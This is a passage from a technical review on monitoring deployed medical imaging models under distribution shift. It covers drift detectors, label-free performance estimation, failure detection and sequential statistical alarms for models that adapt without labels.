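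Large samples can also lead to alarms about harmless changes, because with enough cases even a trivial difference produces a low p-value. Koch and colleagues note that not every shift calls for corrective action. Badea and colleagues recommend that, if only the features have changed, staff check scanners and image processing before withdrawing the model. Kore and colleagues suggest using an alarm to decide when to pay for new labels.

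### Harm without drift

Missing a real change is more dangerous than a false alarm, because nothing prompts anyone to look. A concept shift, such as the new HbA1c threshold for diabetes, may leave the distribution of inputs unchanged. If it does, the distribution of a fixed model's outputs won't change either, because each output depends only on the input. Feature and output monitors will then raise alarms only by chance, however many patients they include.

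*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained before vaccines were available to predict deaths from COVID-19. It would dangerously overestimate patients' risk once most of them had been vaccinated. If their X-rays also looked milder, a monitor might detect that, but it couldn't measure how much the risk had fallen. Soin and colleagues assumed in their experiments that no concept shift occurred.

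An output monitor can also miss harm from covariate shift. Suppose a new scanner raises the scores of 50 healthy patients from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers the scores of 50 ill patients from 0.8 to 0.2. The histogram of scores stays the same, but the model is now wrong about all 100 patients. A feature monitor might detect this. But in tests with two other networks, Badea and colleagues found harmful changes that the output monitor detected and the feature monitor missed. A hospital therefore has good reason to use both.

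### Monitoring a model that adapts

None of these studies tested a detector on a model that was adapting without labels, but the way adaptation works suggests that a detector could fail if it uses the adapting model's own features or scores. Many adaptation methods make the model represent new cases more like the source data, so the updates can remove the difference the detector is supposed to measure.

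Recomputing normalisation statistics restores each feature's usual mean, so a detector that compares average normalised features finds no shift. The detector gives the same result whether the recomputation has corrected for a new scanner or removed the signs of disease from a batch that contains only tumour patches.

Score alignment hides shifts from an output test by design, because it gives the new scores the same distribution as the source scores.

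Collapse can hide itself in a similar way. Suppose an adapting model collapses so completely that it gives every image the same score, including images from the source data. If the monitor runs both groups through the current model, every similarity is 1, and

$$\text{MMD}^2 = 1 + 1 - 2 = 0.$$

The worst possible failure then looks like a perfect match. The monitor could avoid this by using source scores saved before deployment. But entropy minimisation makes scores more extreme even when the patients are the same, so an alarm could mean the patients or the model had changed.

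A frozen copy of the original model solves this problem. Staff use it only for measurement, running each new case through both versions. They also have to freeze any image processing that comes before the model, since an update there could hide a shift too. A separate encoder, like those Kore et al. and Roschewitz et al. used, can do the same for features and may detect more, as long as nobody updates it.

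| Comparison | What a difference means |
|---|---|
| Frozen copy on source cases and on new cases | The cases have changed (data drift) |
| Frozen copy and adapting model on the same new cases | Updates have changed the model's answers (model drift) |
| Frozen copy and adapting model on the same labelled source cases | Updates have changed the model's accuracy under the original conditions |

Comparing the adapted tumour classifier with a frozen copy would have revealed a large change in its answers at both hospital 4 and hospital 5, but the size of the change wouldn't have shown that adaptation helped at hospital 4 and ruined the classifier at hospital 5. Testing both versions on labelled source cases can reveal that the model has forgotten its original task, but not whether it is right about the new hospital's patients.

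After a permanent change, such as a new scanner, the frozen copy may raise an alarm in every window. Staff then need a new reference set to detect the next change. If they build it from recent unlabelled cases, the monitor will treat any existing fault as normal, so they should first label a sample and check the model's accuracy.

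## Estimating accuracy from unlabelled cases

A drift detector can show that a hospital's cases have changed, but not how many of the model's answers are now wrong. Label-free performance estimation estimates the model's accuracy, sensitivity or another measure from its answers on unlabelled cases. Every such estimate depends on an assumption about how the new cases relate to the source data, which a hospital usually can't check without labels.

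### What unlabelled cases leave open

Suppose two hospitals send a model identical sets of images. The model scores every image at 0.7, so it classifies every patient as ill. At one hospital, 70% of the patients are ill, so the model's accuracy is 70%. At the other, the same appearance more often has a harmless cause, so only 40% are ill and the accuracy is 40%. The images, features and scores are the same at both hospitals, so no statistic calculated from them can distinguish the two accuracies, however many images are collected.

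*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that estimating a model's accuracy from a new hospital's unlabelled cases is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible model for that hospital. Even someone with perfect knowledge of the source data, $P_s(X, Y)$, and of the distribution of inputs at the new hospital, $P_t(X)$, could work out an arbitrary model's accuracy there only if some further assumption determined $P_t(Y \mid X)$, the link between input and correct answer. Anyone who knew that link could also write down the best possible model. Because every method needs such an assumption, no single method can work for every kind of shift.

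Even a hospital that has ruled out concept shift faces this problem. Suppose a model either flags or clears each patient. Among 1,000 source patients, half of them ill, it flags 450 of the 500 ill patients and 150 of the 500 healthy ones, so its accuracy is 80%. At a new hospital it flags 400 of 1,000 patients. Under covariate shift, a flagged patient is as likely to be ill as before. Under prevalence shift, the model still flags 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, so about 167 patients must be ill to produce 400 flags.

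| Per 1,000 patients at the new hospital | Covariate shift | Prevalence shift |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 300 of 400 (75%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) |
| Correctly cleared | 525 of 600 (87.5%) | 583 of 600 (97.2%) |
| Accuracy | 82.5% | 73.3% |

The same 400 flags could mean that accuracy has risen slightly and positive predictive value has stayed the same, or that accuracy has fallen by seven points and positive predictive value has halved. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with continuous data, in which any method that estimates accuracy correctly under one kind of shift gets it wrong under the other.

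Each method therefore adds an assumption of its own.

| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Reweighting source cases by their inputs | Patients with the same inputs have the same chance of disease as before |
| Reweighting source cases by their diagnosis | The condition looks the same as before |
| Average confidence | The model is calibrated on the new cases |
| Difference of confidences | Accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does |
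| Average threshold confidence | The share of cases above a fixed confidence level still matches accuracy |
| Agreement between models | Models disagree about as often as they are wrong |
| Reverse classification accuracy | Software that learns from a good new outline can outline at least one similar old scan |

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied these methods under strong assumptions about where a change comes from. In practice a hospital could get a new mix of patients and a fault in its data in the same month.

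### Three estimates based on confidence

The most common methods use the model's confidence in its answers. If the model gives patient $i$ a probability of disease $p_i$, and the threshold is 0.5, its confidence $s_i$ is the larger of $p_i$ and $1 - p_i$.

Confidence-based estimation takes the average over the $n$ new cases:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i.$$

This average equals the accuracy if the model is calibrated, but neural networks tend to be overconfident.

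Difference of confidences (DoC) allows for this by starting from the accuracy on labelled source cases and subtracting the fall in average confidence:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}} = \text{acc}_s - (\bar{s}_s - \bar{s}_t).$$

Average threshold confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, uses labelled source cases to choose a threshold $\tau$. The share of source cases with a confidence above $\tau$ must equal the model's accuracy on them. The estimate for the new hospital is then the share of new cases above the same threshold:

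$$\widehat{\text{acc}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[s_i > \tau].$$

In a hypothetical example, a model gives five patients scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. It calls the first three ill and the other two healthy, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, which average 76%. On source cases, the model had an accuracy of 80%, an average confidence of 84% and an ATC threshold of 0.65. DoC gives an estimated accuracy of 80 − (84 − 76) = 72% for the five patients, and ATC gives 80%, because four of the five confidences exceed 0.65.

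Suppose entropy minimisation then sharpens the scores to 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.02. Each score stays on the same side of 0.5, so the model makes the same five decisions with the same accuracy, but all three accuracy estimates rise sharply.

| Estimate | Before sharpening | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 76% | 97% |
| DoC | 72% | 93% |
| ATC | 80% | 100% |

A developer could run the labelled source cases through the adapted model and recalculate the DoC and ATC settings. This would correct the estimates only if adaptation had inflated confidence equally on the source and new cases, but adaptation updates the model using the new cases.

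The effect is large in practice. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) adapted a model to small photographs in 100 classes, with 15 kinds of artificial fault introduced one after another. As Tent failed, the model's accuracy fell while its confidence rose. Even after temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, the average-confidence estimate had a mean error of 58 percentage points with Tent and 77 with EATA, which also failed.

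Another estimate was the adapted models' accuracy on labelled, clean source photographs. This came within 11 percentage points of the true accuracy on faulty photographs for Tent, and within 2 for EATA, because both models had become inaccurate on the source photographs too. The estimate was wrong by 46 points for CoTTA, which was still accurate on the source photographs but much less accurate on the faulty ones.

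Confidence-based estimates are better suited to a locked model, because its confidence can change only when the cases do. A hospital could calculate them for the frozen copy of an adapting model, but they would estimate the accuracy of that copy, not of the version staff use.

### How large the errors are

On everyday photographs, satellite images and product reviews, ATC was usually two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. Garg and colleagues report average errors of 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points on most of their datasets. The errors were larger when the new data contained unfamiliar subtypes of a known class, as when a model learns "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others. In those cases, the best version of ATC was off by 7 to 18 points and average confidence by 22 to 30. The same problem could arise in a hospital if the source data lacked a subtype of a disease.

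In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) tested the methods on three large collections of chest X-rays, one from Spain and two from the United States. They trained models to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung, then estimated each model's performance on held-out X-rays from its own collection and on the other two.

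They also extended ATC and DoC beyond accuracy. Their versions use separate thresholds or corrections for flagged and cleared patients, which gives estimates of the positive predictive value (PPV) and negative predictive value (NPV). Multiplying these by the numbers of flagged and cleared patients gives the expected numbers of correct flags and correct clearances. The remaining patients in each group are the expected false alarms and missed cases. Sensitivity and other measures can be calculated from these four counts.

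| Average error, percentage points | Accuracy, own collection | Accuracy, other collections | PPV, own collection | PPV, other collections | Sensitivity, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 2.4 | 6.4 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 12.4 |
| ATC | 0.3 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 23.6 | 16.0 |
| ATC, separate groups | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 14.8 | 10.5 |
| DoC | 0.3 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 19.2 | 14.6 |
| DoC, separate groups | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 18.8 |

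Accuracy estimates were off by about 0.7 points on average for cases from the model's own collection and 5 points for cases from other collections. Estimates of PPV were much worse, and the one based on average confidence was off by 47 points even on X-rays from the model's own collection. Flühmann and colleagues attribute this error to poor calibration.

A method that relies on the model's scores can be nearly right about accuracy but badly wrong about PPV. Suppose a model flags 40 of 1,000 patients with an average score of 0.7, but only 10 of them are ill. The method expects 28 correct flags and estimates a PPV of 70%, when the true figure is 25%. The 18 flags it wrongly counts as correct raise the accuracy estimate by only 1.8 points, because most of the 1,000 patients are healthy and not flagged. A hospital that validated the method on accuracy alone wouldn't notice the error in PPV.

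Labelling a small random sample can work as well as these methods. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, checking about 40 randomly chosen X-rays also gives an average error of 5 points, and matching the best method in the table takes about 130. For a PPV near 50%, checking seven randomly chosen flagged X-rays gives an average error of about 15 points, as good as any of the label-free estimates outside the home collection. These comparisons assume that the labels are correct and arrive in time, but where an expert can label a scan the same day, an afternoon of labelling could be more informative than the estimator.

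Flühmann and colleagues also created artificial shifts. In one experiment they added white bars to the X-rays, mostly to those of patients with fluid around the lungs, so that the model learned to rely on the bars. When they weakened the link between the bars and the disease, the model's performance fell, and the estimates fell too, but not far enough.

In another experiment, Flühmann and colleagues varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 5% to 95%, starting from 38% in the original data. All the methods failed systematically as the share moved away from 38%, but in different ways. The simple versions of ATC and DoC remained fairly accurate for sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend on prevalence, but didn't track changes in PPV. The versions with separate groups tracked PPV better, though still with large errors, but were worse for sensitivity and specificity.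 A hospital would therefore need to know whether prevalence had changed before choosing an estimator. Flühmann and colleagues recommend using a shift detector alongside the estimates, but detectors that identify prevalence shift can depend on the same model's scores.

More recent work has reduced these errors, but the weak points remain. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) fit a separate correction for each class, because a model trained mostly on common conditions tends to be overconfident about those and underconfident about rare ones. They then average several estimators. Across three classification tasks, one with skin lesions and two with everyday photographs, this lowered the average estimation error from 4.9 to 3.1 points for accuracy, from 19.4 to 15.8 for sensitivity and from 27.3 to 24.1 for PPV. When prevalence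 differs from the source data or the condition is very rare, they advise treating the PPV estimate as rough and confirming it on a modest labelled sample. They recommend the same for any severe shift, because the estimate can't be guaranteed without assumptions.

A hospital can choose between six general-purpose X-ray networks by ranking them on its own patients, even if it can't tell how accurate each one is. To produce such a ranking, *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) groups the new X-rays by each network's output probability and estimates how thoroughly each group mixes ill and healthy patients. In the best case, the ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the true one, which for six networks means that two adjacent ones were swapped. The top-ranked network could still be too inaccurate to use.

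### Agreement between models

If several models give different results for the same scan, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because they may all make the same error.

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, used agreement between models to monitor a commercial product that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Confidence-based methods can't be used because the vendor doesn't disclose the product's scores or how it works. Fang and colleagues trained five networks for the same task on 18,370 public scans and counted how many agreed with the product on each new scan. They tested this method on 2,919 scans from Stanford.

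| Agreement with the product | Product correct | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five submodels | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| Fewer than five | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Agreement among the submodels helps predict accuracy, since the product was wrong four times as often when at least one disagreed. But the submodels also shared many mistakes. All five supported the wrong answer in 138 of the product's 592 errors. If each had chosen by coin toss, that would have happened in about 19 (one in 32). The 138 scans mostly showed very faint bleeds, or calcium deposits and other features that look like blood, and such images are hard for any model.

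In 117 of the 138 cases, the product and all five submodels missed a bleed. Among the scans that all six models called clear, 12% contained one. Bleeds were unusually common in this dataset, at 45% of scans. If only 5% of scans had bleeds, the same error rates would leave a bleed in about 1% of the scans that all six models called clear. Fang and colleagues warn that unanimous wrong answers could give radiologists false confidence.

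The value of the warnings also depended on prevalence. The monitor flagged a positive answer for closer reading when no more than two submodels agreed with it, and a negative answer only when none did. Fang and colleagues assumed that radiologists would correct every flagged mistake. For positive answers, these corrections would raise accuracy by 4.7% in relative terms at a prevalence of 30% and by 38% at a prevalence of 5%, with fewer than 1% false alarms. For negative answers at 5% prevalence, accuracy would rise by only 0.4%, with 1.4% false alarms.

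An ensemble like this would have an advantage with an adapting model because the submodels stay fixed when the product updates itself. If the product collapsed and called every scan clear, the submodels would start to disagree with it. A new scanner could still cause errors in all of them. The method also still depends on labels, because someone has to label thousands of scans to train the submodels. Fang and colleagues report in their 2026 brief that the monitor's performance varied with patients' sex, age and race.

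A cheaper method makes the copies from the adapting model itself. Lee and colleagues use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network. They run each batch through the model and through ten dropout copies, and take the share of disagreements as the estimated error rate. On its own this fails when adaptation fails, because an overconfident model gives the same wrong answer even with parts missing. They therefore multiply the disagreement by a penalty that grows as the answers concentrate on a few classes:

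$$\widehat{\text{error}} = \left(\frac{E}{E_{\max}}\right)^{-3} \times \text{disagreement},$$

where $E$ is the entropy of the copies' average prediction over the batch, and $E_{\max}$ is its value when all classes are equally common. On the photographs for which average confidence was wrong by 58 points with Tent, this estimate was wrong by 6.

The penalty assumes that a model that works well spreads its answers evenly, which doesn't hold in screening. Suppose such a model gives people a 5% probability of disease on average. $E/E_{\max}$ is then 0.29 and the penalty is about 43. If the copies disagree about 1% of people, the formula estimates an error rate of 43%. The formula can also underestimate error after a complete collapse. If every copy gives every patient the same answer, disagreement is zero, so the estimated error is zero for any finite penalty.

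Lee and colleagues also used the estimates to decide when to reset an adapting model. They reset it when five consecutive estimates fell below the previous five or when estimated accuracy dropped below a fixed minimum. This improved accuracy by an average of 11.7 points across six adaptation methods. Nearly all the gain came from Tent and EATA, which were failing. Three methods that had been working lost 5 to 6 points because of unnecessary resets.

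### Estimating the quality of an outline

When a model outlines an organ or tumour, an estimator can use the shape of the outline as well as the model's confidence. *Reverse Classification Accuracy* (2017) introduced a method that tests the outline by training on it. The software:

1. takes one new scan and the model's outline of it;
2. trains a small, separate segmentation program on that scan alone, treating the outline as correct;
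3. uses this program to outline reference scans for which expert outlines exist;
4. reports the best Dice score on any reference scan as the estimated quality of the original outline.

The idea is that a program trained on a poor outline will do badly on every reference scan. The software takes the best score rather than the average because even a perfect outline may be useful only for patients with similar anatomy. According to *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), one of the most accurate versions aligns the new scan with a reference scan and transfers the outline to the reference, without training a network.

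This estimate uses only the finished outline, so sharpened confidence can't inflate it. But the method needs reference scans that resemble the new one. If a new scanner makes tissue look different, a program that learned from a correct outline could fail on every old scan, and the estimate would be too low.

*ConfIC-RCA* (2025) replaces the training step with a network that can outline an organ after seeing a few examples, and it selects the reference scans most similar to the new one. It also uses conformal prediction to give a range for the Dice score with a statistical guarantee. Conformal prediction usually requires new cases to be exchangeable with (statistically indistinguishable from) the reference cases, which they are not after a distribution shift.

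For a model that is adapting, Zhou, Wu and colleagues, in *TEGDA*, presented at the MICCAI medical-imaging conference in 2025, estimate quality from dropout copies. They measure the average overlap between the model's outline and those of ten copies. Because the copies tend to agree about the interior of an organ and differ only at its edge, this overlap is usually higher than the true Dice score. They therefore multiply it by a confidence factor:

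$$q = \left(1 - \frac{E_{\text{avg}}}{\log C}\right) \times \text{overlap},$$

where $E_{\text{avg}}$ is a measure of the average entropy per pixel and $C$ is the number of classes. The software then uses $q$ to control adaptation. A scan with a high $q$ has more influence on the updates, and the averaged teacher moves further towards the student after it.

On heart MRI scans from one unfamiliar scanner manufacturer, $q$ had a correlation of 0.83 with the true Dice score, higher than any alternative tested. The adapted model's average Dice score on those scans was 83.8%, compared with 77.1% without adaptation and 80.8% for the best existing method. In a harder test, where a model trained on adults' brain tumours was used on children's, the average Dice score rose from 53.2% to 58.3%.

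A high correlation means that $q$ can sort good outlines from bad ones, but not that a $q$ of 0.8 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.8. The comparison also rescaled each method's scores before plotting them. The confidence factor is vulnerable to the sharpening problem too. With two classes, if adaptation moves every pixel from 80% to 98% certainty, the factor rises from 0.64 to 0.93. If the overlap doesn't fall, the estimated quality then rises by at least 45%, even though the outline hasn't moved.

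### Confident errors in single cases

Even a correct estimate of a model's accuracy across a whole hospital doesn't identify which cases the model gets wrong. Software could refer low-confidence cases to a doctor and accept the model's output for the rest, but this works only if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) tested nine ways of scoring confidence on chest X-rays, skin photographs, microscope images of cells and CT scans of lung nodules.

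The measure averages the error rate as the software removes cases one at a time, starting with the least confident. Suppose a model is wrong about one of five cases. If that case has the lowest confidence, the error rate starts at 20% and falls to zero after the first removal, for an average of 4%. If it has the highest confidence, the error rate rises from 20% to 100% as the other cases are removed, for an average of 46%. The measure therefore rises with both the number of errors and the model's confidence in them.

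| Plain confidence score | Familiar data | Images from other sources | Unfamiliar subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 23.1% | Not tested |
| Skin photographs | 0.5% | 0.8% | 49.3% |
| Cell images | 13.3% | 32.4% | Not tested |
| Lung nodules | 6.7% | Not tested | 12.1% |

The skin model was almost perfect on familiar data and performed well on images from another clinic. On lesion types absent from its training data, its average error rate was close to half, even though the measure gives credit for removing doubtful cases first. None of the nine scores brought that rate below 45%.

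More elaborate scores rarely helped. Averaging over dropout copies gave the best results overall, but it beat plain confidence by only about one percentage point on chest X-rays from other sources. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) had already found that no advanced score consistently beat plain confidence on medical images. Bungert and colleagues conclude that none of the scores can reliably prevent silent failures.

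Better calibration wouldn't solve this either. If a perfectly calibrated model gives its answers for 1,000 patients a confidence of 0.9, about 100 of them will be wrong, and the scores won't show which. The average confidence would correctly estimate accuracy at 90%, but referring only cases below 0.8 for review would miss every error.

Which score worked best also depended on the hospital. One method was the best of the nine when the new skin photographs came from a cancer centre in New York, but others did better when the photographs came from a hospital in Barcelona. A third hospital without labels of its own could not tell which result applied to it.

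## Statistical alarms for a model that keeps changing

Hospital staff need a rule for when to stop using a model, as well as an estimate of its accuracy. The rule should raise an alarm once the error rate has probably passed a limit. It also has to account for how often staff check the error rate, because every check is another chance of a false alarm.

### Why repeated checks need different statistics

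An ordinary confidence interval is valid for one check on a sample whose size the analyst chose in advance. For example, a 90% lower bound on an error rate is higher than the true rate in about 10% of samples. If staff recalculate the bound as cases arrive and act the first time it crosses a limit, they are much more likely to act on a bound that is too high.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, measured this effect on simulated data with a known average. When they calculated an ordinary 90% bound once per sample, it was wrong about 10% of the time, as intended. When they recalculated it throughout a run of 1,000 observations, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

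A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals $C_n$, one for each sample size $n$, that are all correct together with a chosen probability:

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n \geq 1) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the true value and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of any error, however long monitoring continues. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, gives a simple way to build one. It divides $\delta$ among all possible sample sizes, with smaller shares for later ones:

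$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}, \qquad C_n = \hat{\theta}_n \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}.$$

With $\delta$ at 5% and 1,000 cases, the margin is 9.5 percentage points. For a single check, $\delta$ replaces $\delta_n$ in the formula, and the margin is 4.3 points. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that dividing $\delta$ this way is wasteful, because successive checks reuse most of the same data. They use narrower sequences that account for this overlap and for how much the observations vary.

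Some monitoring systems do not use these methods yet. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), about decision systems whose correct answers arrive late, explains why continuous monitoring needs confidence sequences but uses simple thresholds in its own evaluation.

### Alarms for a fixed model

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their alarm for a fixed model whose labels arrive during use, either at once or in delayed batches. It tracks the running error, which is the model's average error rate from the start of monitoring up to case $t$. The software calculates an upper bound $U$ on the error rate in the source data and a lower confidence sequence $L_t$ for the running error. It raises an alarm when

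$$L_t > U + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the increase the hospital is willing to tolerate. If $U$ has a 2.5% chance of being too low and $L_t$ a 17.5% chance of ever being too high, the chance of any false alarm is at most 20%.

Unlike a drift detector, this alarm does not respond to harmless changes. In one test, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and set the tolerance at 10 percentage points. The only distortion that consistently triggered the alarm was moving the digit within the image, which looks like the mildest one to a person.

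Like any running average, the running error rises slowly if a model fails after a long period of working well. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a faster option, which starts a new test at every time step and raises an alarm as soon as any test does. But it only guarantees that the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ steps. With daily checks and $\delta$ at 20%, that minimum is five days. A hospital would need a $\delta$ of about 0.3% to guarantee an average of a year, which delays genuine alarms. In any such scheme, small increases in error take longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows that the expected delay of its method depends inversely on the size of the increase.

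*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for new labels by training a second model on labelled source cases to predict the size of the first model's error on each case. The method marks a new case as suspect if its predicted error is above a threshold. Some suspect cases will turn out to be fine, so it takes the share of new cases marked suspect and subtracts the share of source cases that were suspect but fine. The result is a lower bound on the share of new cases with a large error.

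This works only if cases that the second model scores high despite small errors are no more common in use than in the source data. The second model doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it usually gives higher scores to cases with larger errors.

The largest test used US census data. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model for each state to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states over five years. The alarm detected 48% of the shifts that increased the model's error, and only about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected only 1% of these shifts. The researchers counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been trivial.

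### Extending the alarm to an adapting model

Schirmer and colleagues extended this approach to models that update themselves. Let $p_0$ be the original model, $p_k$ the version in use for batch $k$, and $R_k(p_k)$ that version's true error rate on the batch. The test compares two hypotheses:

$$H_0: \ \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k(p_k) \leq R_0(p_0) + \epsilon \quad \text{for every } t,$$

$$H_1: \ \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k(p_k) > R_0(p_0) + \epsilon \quad \text{for some } t.$$

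The error on each batch is calculated for the model version that handled it, so the running error reflects the answers staff received. The limit depends on the original model's error on source data and stays the same when the model changes.

Instead of training a second model, Schirmer and colleagues use the adapting model's own uncertainty $u$, which is 1 minus the probability it gives its answer. A case counts as uncertain if $u$ is above a threshold $\lambda$. The error rate can then be written exactly as

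$$\text{error} = \text{uncertain} - \text{uncertain but right} + \text{confident but wrong},$$

where each term is a share of all cases. Without labels, the software can measure only the share of uncertain cases. It replaces the other two terms with a figure from the labelled source data, which gives the lower bound

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k(p_k) \geq \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} P_k(u_k > \lambda_k) - P_0(u_0 > \lambda_0,\ \text{right}).$$

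The bound holds if, on average, the share of new cases that are uncertain but right is no larger than the same share in the source data plus the share of new cases that are confident but wrong. This condition is less strict than Amoukou and colleagues' assumption, which leaves out the last term.

### Resetting the threshold after each update

A fixed threshold would soon stop working because entropy minimisation and similar updates inflate the model's confidence, so fewer of its wrong answers would count as uncertain.

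The software therefore stores labelled source cases, 1,000 in the main experiments. After each update it:

1. runs the stored cases through the new version of the model;
2. checks which answers are wrong;
3. chooses the threshold that best separates wrong answers from right ones;
4. applies that threshold to the new batch.

To choose the threshold, it maximises the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

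where $TP$ is the number of wrong answers above the threshold, $FP$ the number of right answers above it and $FN$ the number of wrong answers below it. This corrects for a general rise in confidence as long as the model remains less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

The vendor or hospital must keep the labelled cases as long as the model is in use. With batches of 32 images, the software also analyses about 31 stored images for every new one. Schirmer and colleagues suggest that future versions could recalibrate less often.

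### A worked example

Suppose a model was wrong about 5.7% of 1,000 stored cases. An allowance for chance of 4.3 points raises the upper bound to 10%, and a tolerance of 5 points sets the alarm limit at 15%. Among the same stored cases, 8% were uncertain but right. At the new hospital, 30% of cases are uncertain. The estimated error is therefore at least

$$30\% - 8\% = 22\%.$$

This is above the limit, but both percentages come from samples, so the software has to subtract a finite-sample correction for each before comparing the result with 15%. The 8% comes from a fixed set of 1,000 cases, so its correction stays at 4.3 points. The correction for the 30% shrinks as new cases arrive. The table uses a one-sided version of the simple confidence sequence above, with a total false-alarm chance of 20%.

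| New cases | Correction for the 30% | Lower bound on error | Alarm at 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.2 points | 5.5% | No |
| 2,000 | 6.6 points | 11.1% | No |
| 5,000 | 4.4 points | 13.3% | No |
| 20,000 | 2.4 points | 15.3% | Yes |

The alarm comes after about 15,000 cases, or 75 days in a department that reads 200 scans a day. If 50% of cases were uncertain instead of 30%, it would come after about 120 cases. Schirmer and colleagues use a narrower sequence, so their alarm would need fewer cases at 30%, but a moderate increase in error would still take much longer to detect than a severe one.

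### What the experiments found

Schirmer and colleagues tested the alarm on everyday photographs with added noise, American school portraits and satellite images. Under the most severe noise, it went off in fewer than 25 steps, or 800 photographs, with every adaptation method in the main comparison. It also detected the rise in error on the portraits, where a model trained on pictures from 1930 to 1969 classified later ones by gender.

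There were no false alarms on unaltered photographs or on the satellite images, where the error rose steadily but stayed below the limit. Using uncertainty directly in place of the true error was much less reliable. It caused a false alarm with CoTTA on unaltered photographs and failed to detect the rise in error on the portraits with every method.

In another experiment, Schirmer and colleagues deliberately made Tent collapse by using very large updates. The model soon gave every photograph the same label, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards. Resetting the threshold probably helped, because a model that gives only one answer in a task with 1,000 classes is also wrong about almost all of the stored cases. The best threshold is then one at which nearly every case counts as uncertain.

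The alarm failed with methods that adapt only the last layer, such as T3A. With these methods, the model's uncertainty scores were initially similar for every case, so no threshold separated right answers from wrong ones, and the alarm did not go off under severe noise. Measuring uncertainty by each case's distance from the nearest class prototype worked better. A hospital would therefore have to match the uncertainty measure to the adaptation method and would need labelled tests to confirm the match.

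### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the alarm will detect harm. Detection depends on how the model's errors divide between uncertain and confident answers. In the following hypothetical cases, the source figure is again 8% and the limit 15%, and the samples are large enough to ignore the corrections.

| Share of new cases | Harm detected | False alarm | Harm missed |
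|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain and wrong | 23% | 5% | 5% |
| Uncertain but right | 7% | 25% | 5% |
| Confident but wrong | 2% | 2% | 25% |
| Estimated minimum error | 22% | 22% | 2% |
| True error | 25% | 7% | 30% |
| Does the assumption hold? | Yes | No | Yes |

In the "false alarm" column, a new scanner might have made the model less confident about scans it still reads correctly. The software finds 30% of cases uncertain, the same share as when the harm is real, so telling the two situations apart requires labels.

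In the "harm missed" column, the model is wrong about 30% of patients but gives most of its answers with high confidence. The estimate of at least 2% is correct but useless. The assumption holds easily here because confident errors help satisfy it. A hospital could therefore verify the assumption, get the promised protection against false alarms and still have no warning of a serious failure. Entropy minimisation can cause this situation.

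Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking the assumption requires labels from the new setting. In their labelled tests, the assumption held at most time steps, with small early violations for the satellite images. It failed throughout for the unadapted model under severe noise, because the software doesn't reset the threshold of a model that never changes. The current method is therefore less suitable for a locked model.

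An alarm based on overall error can miss a clinically disastrous change even if it estimates the error rate perfectly. The screening model that collapsed to classifying everyone as healthy had an error rate of 5% before the collapse and 1% afterwards, so such an alarm should not go off. With labels, Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can weight some errors more heavily than others. If a false positive counted as one hundredth of a missed case, the collapse would raise the average loss almost sevenfold.

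The statistics also assume independent observations, which is doubtful for patches from one tissue slide or repeated scans of one patient. If 15,000 patches come from 15 slides, they may carry little more information than 15 observations, and a correction calculated for 15,000 would then be far too small.

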